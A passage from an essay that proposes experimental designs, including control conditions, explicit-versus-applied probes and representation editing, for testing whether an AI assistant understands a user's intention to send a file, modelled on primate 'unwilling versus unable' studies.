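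The file fails to arrive in all four conditions, but its chances of arriving later differ. Chimpanzees in the original test may have responded to whether food was likely to come, and an assistant could likewise respond to whether the file is likely to arrive. To test for this, a fifth log could show Dana willingly trying to upload the file to a server that will be full for a week, so that waiting is pointless. An assistant that responds only to the chances of getting the file this way might treat her like someone who is holding it back. One that recognises what she is trying to do should stop waiting and offer her another way to send it.

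If the assistant does badly, two more checks would help explain why. In separate conversations, the researchers could ask it whether Dana wants to send the spreadsheet. If it answers correctly but still sends the wrong message, it has the same gap between explicit and applied theory of mind that Llama-3.1-8B showed. They could also tell it that Dana doesn't want to share the spreadsheet. If it still offers her another way to send it, its difficulty isn't in reading her intention, and it may be putting the report first.

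The result in the first row of the table would be good evidence of functional intention-reading, but a sceptic could still propose a complicated rule about buttons and networks to explain it. Tests in different settings, such as one where a neighbour fails to hand over a key, would make such a rule less plausible. Researchers can also look for the process inside the model. Asterisk describes how researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then also recommended the tower to visitors to Italy. If researchers could find where an assistant represents Dana as willing, they could edit that representation without changing the log. If the assistant's message then changed, this would show that its choice depended on what it took her to want. Nobody has been able to test this so directly in a dog.
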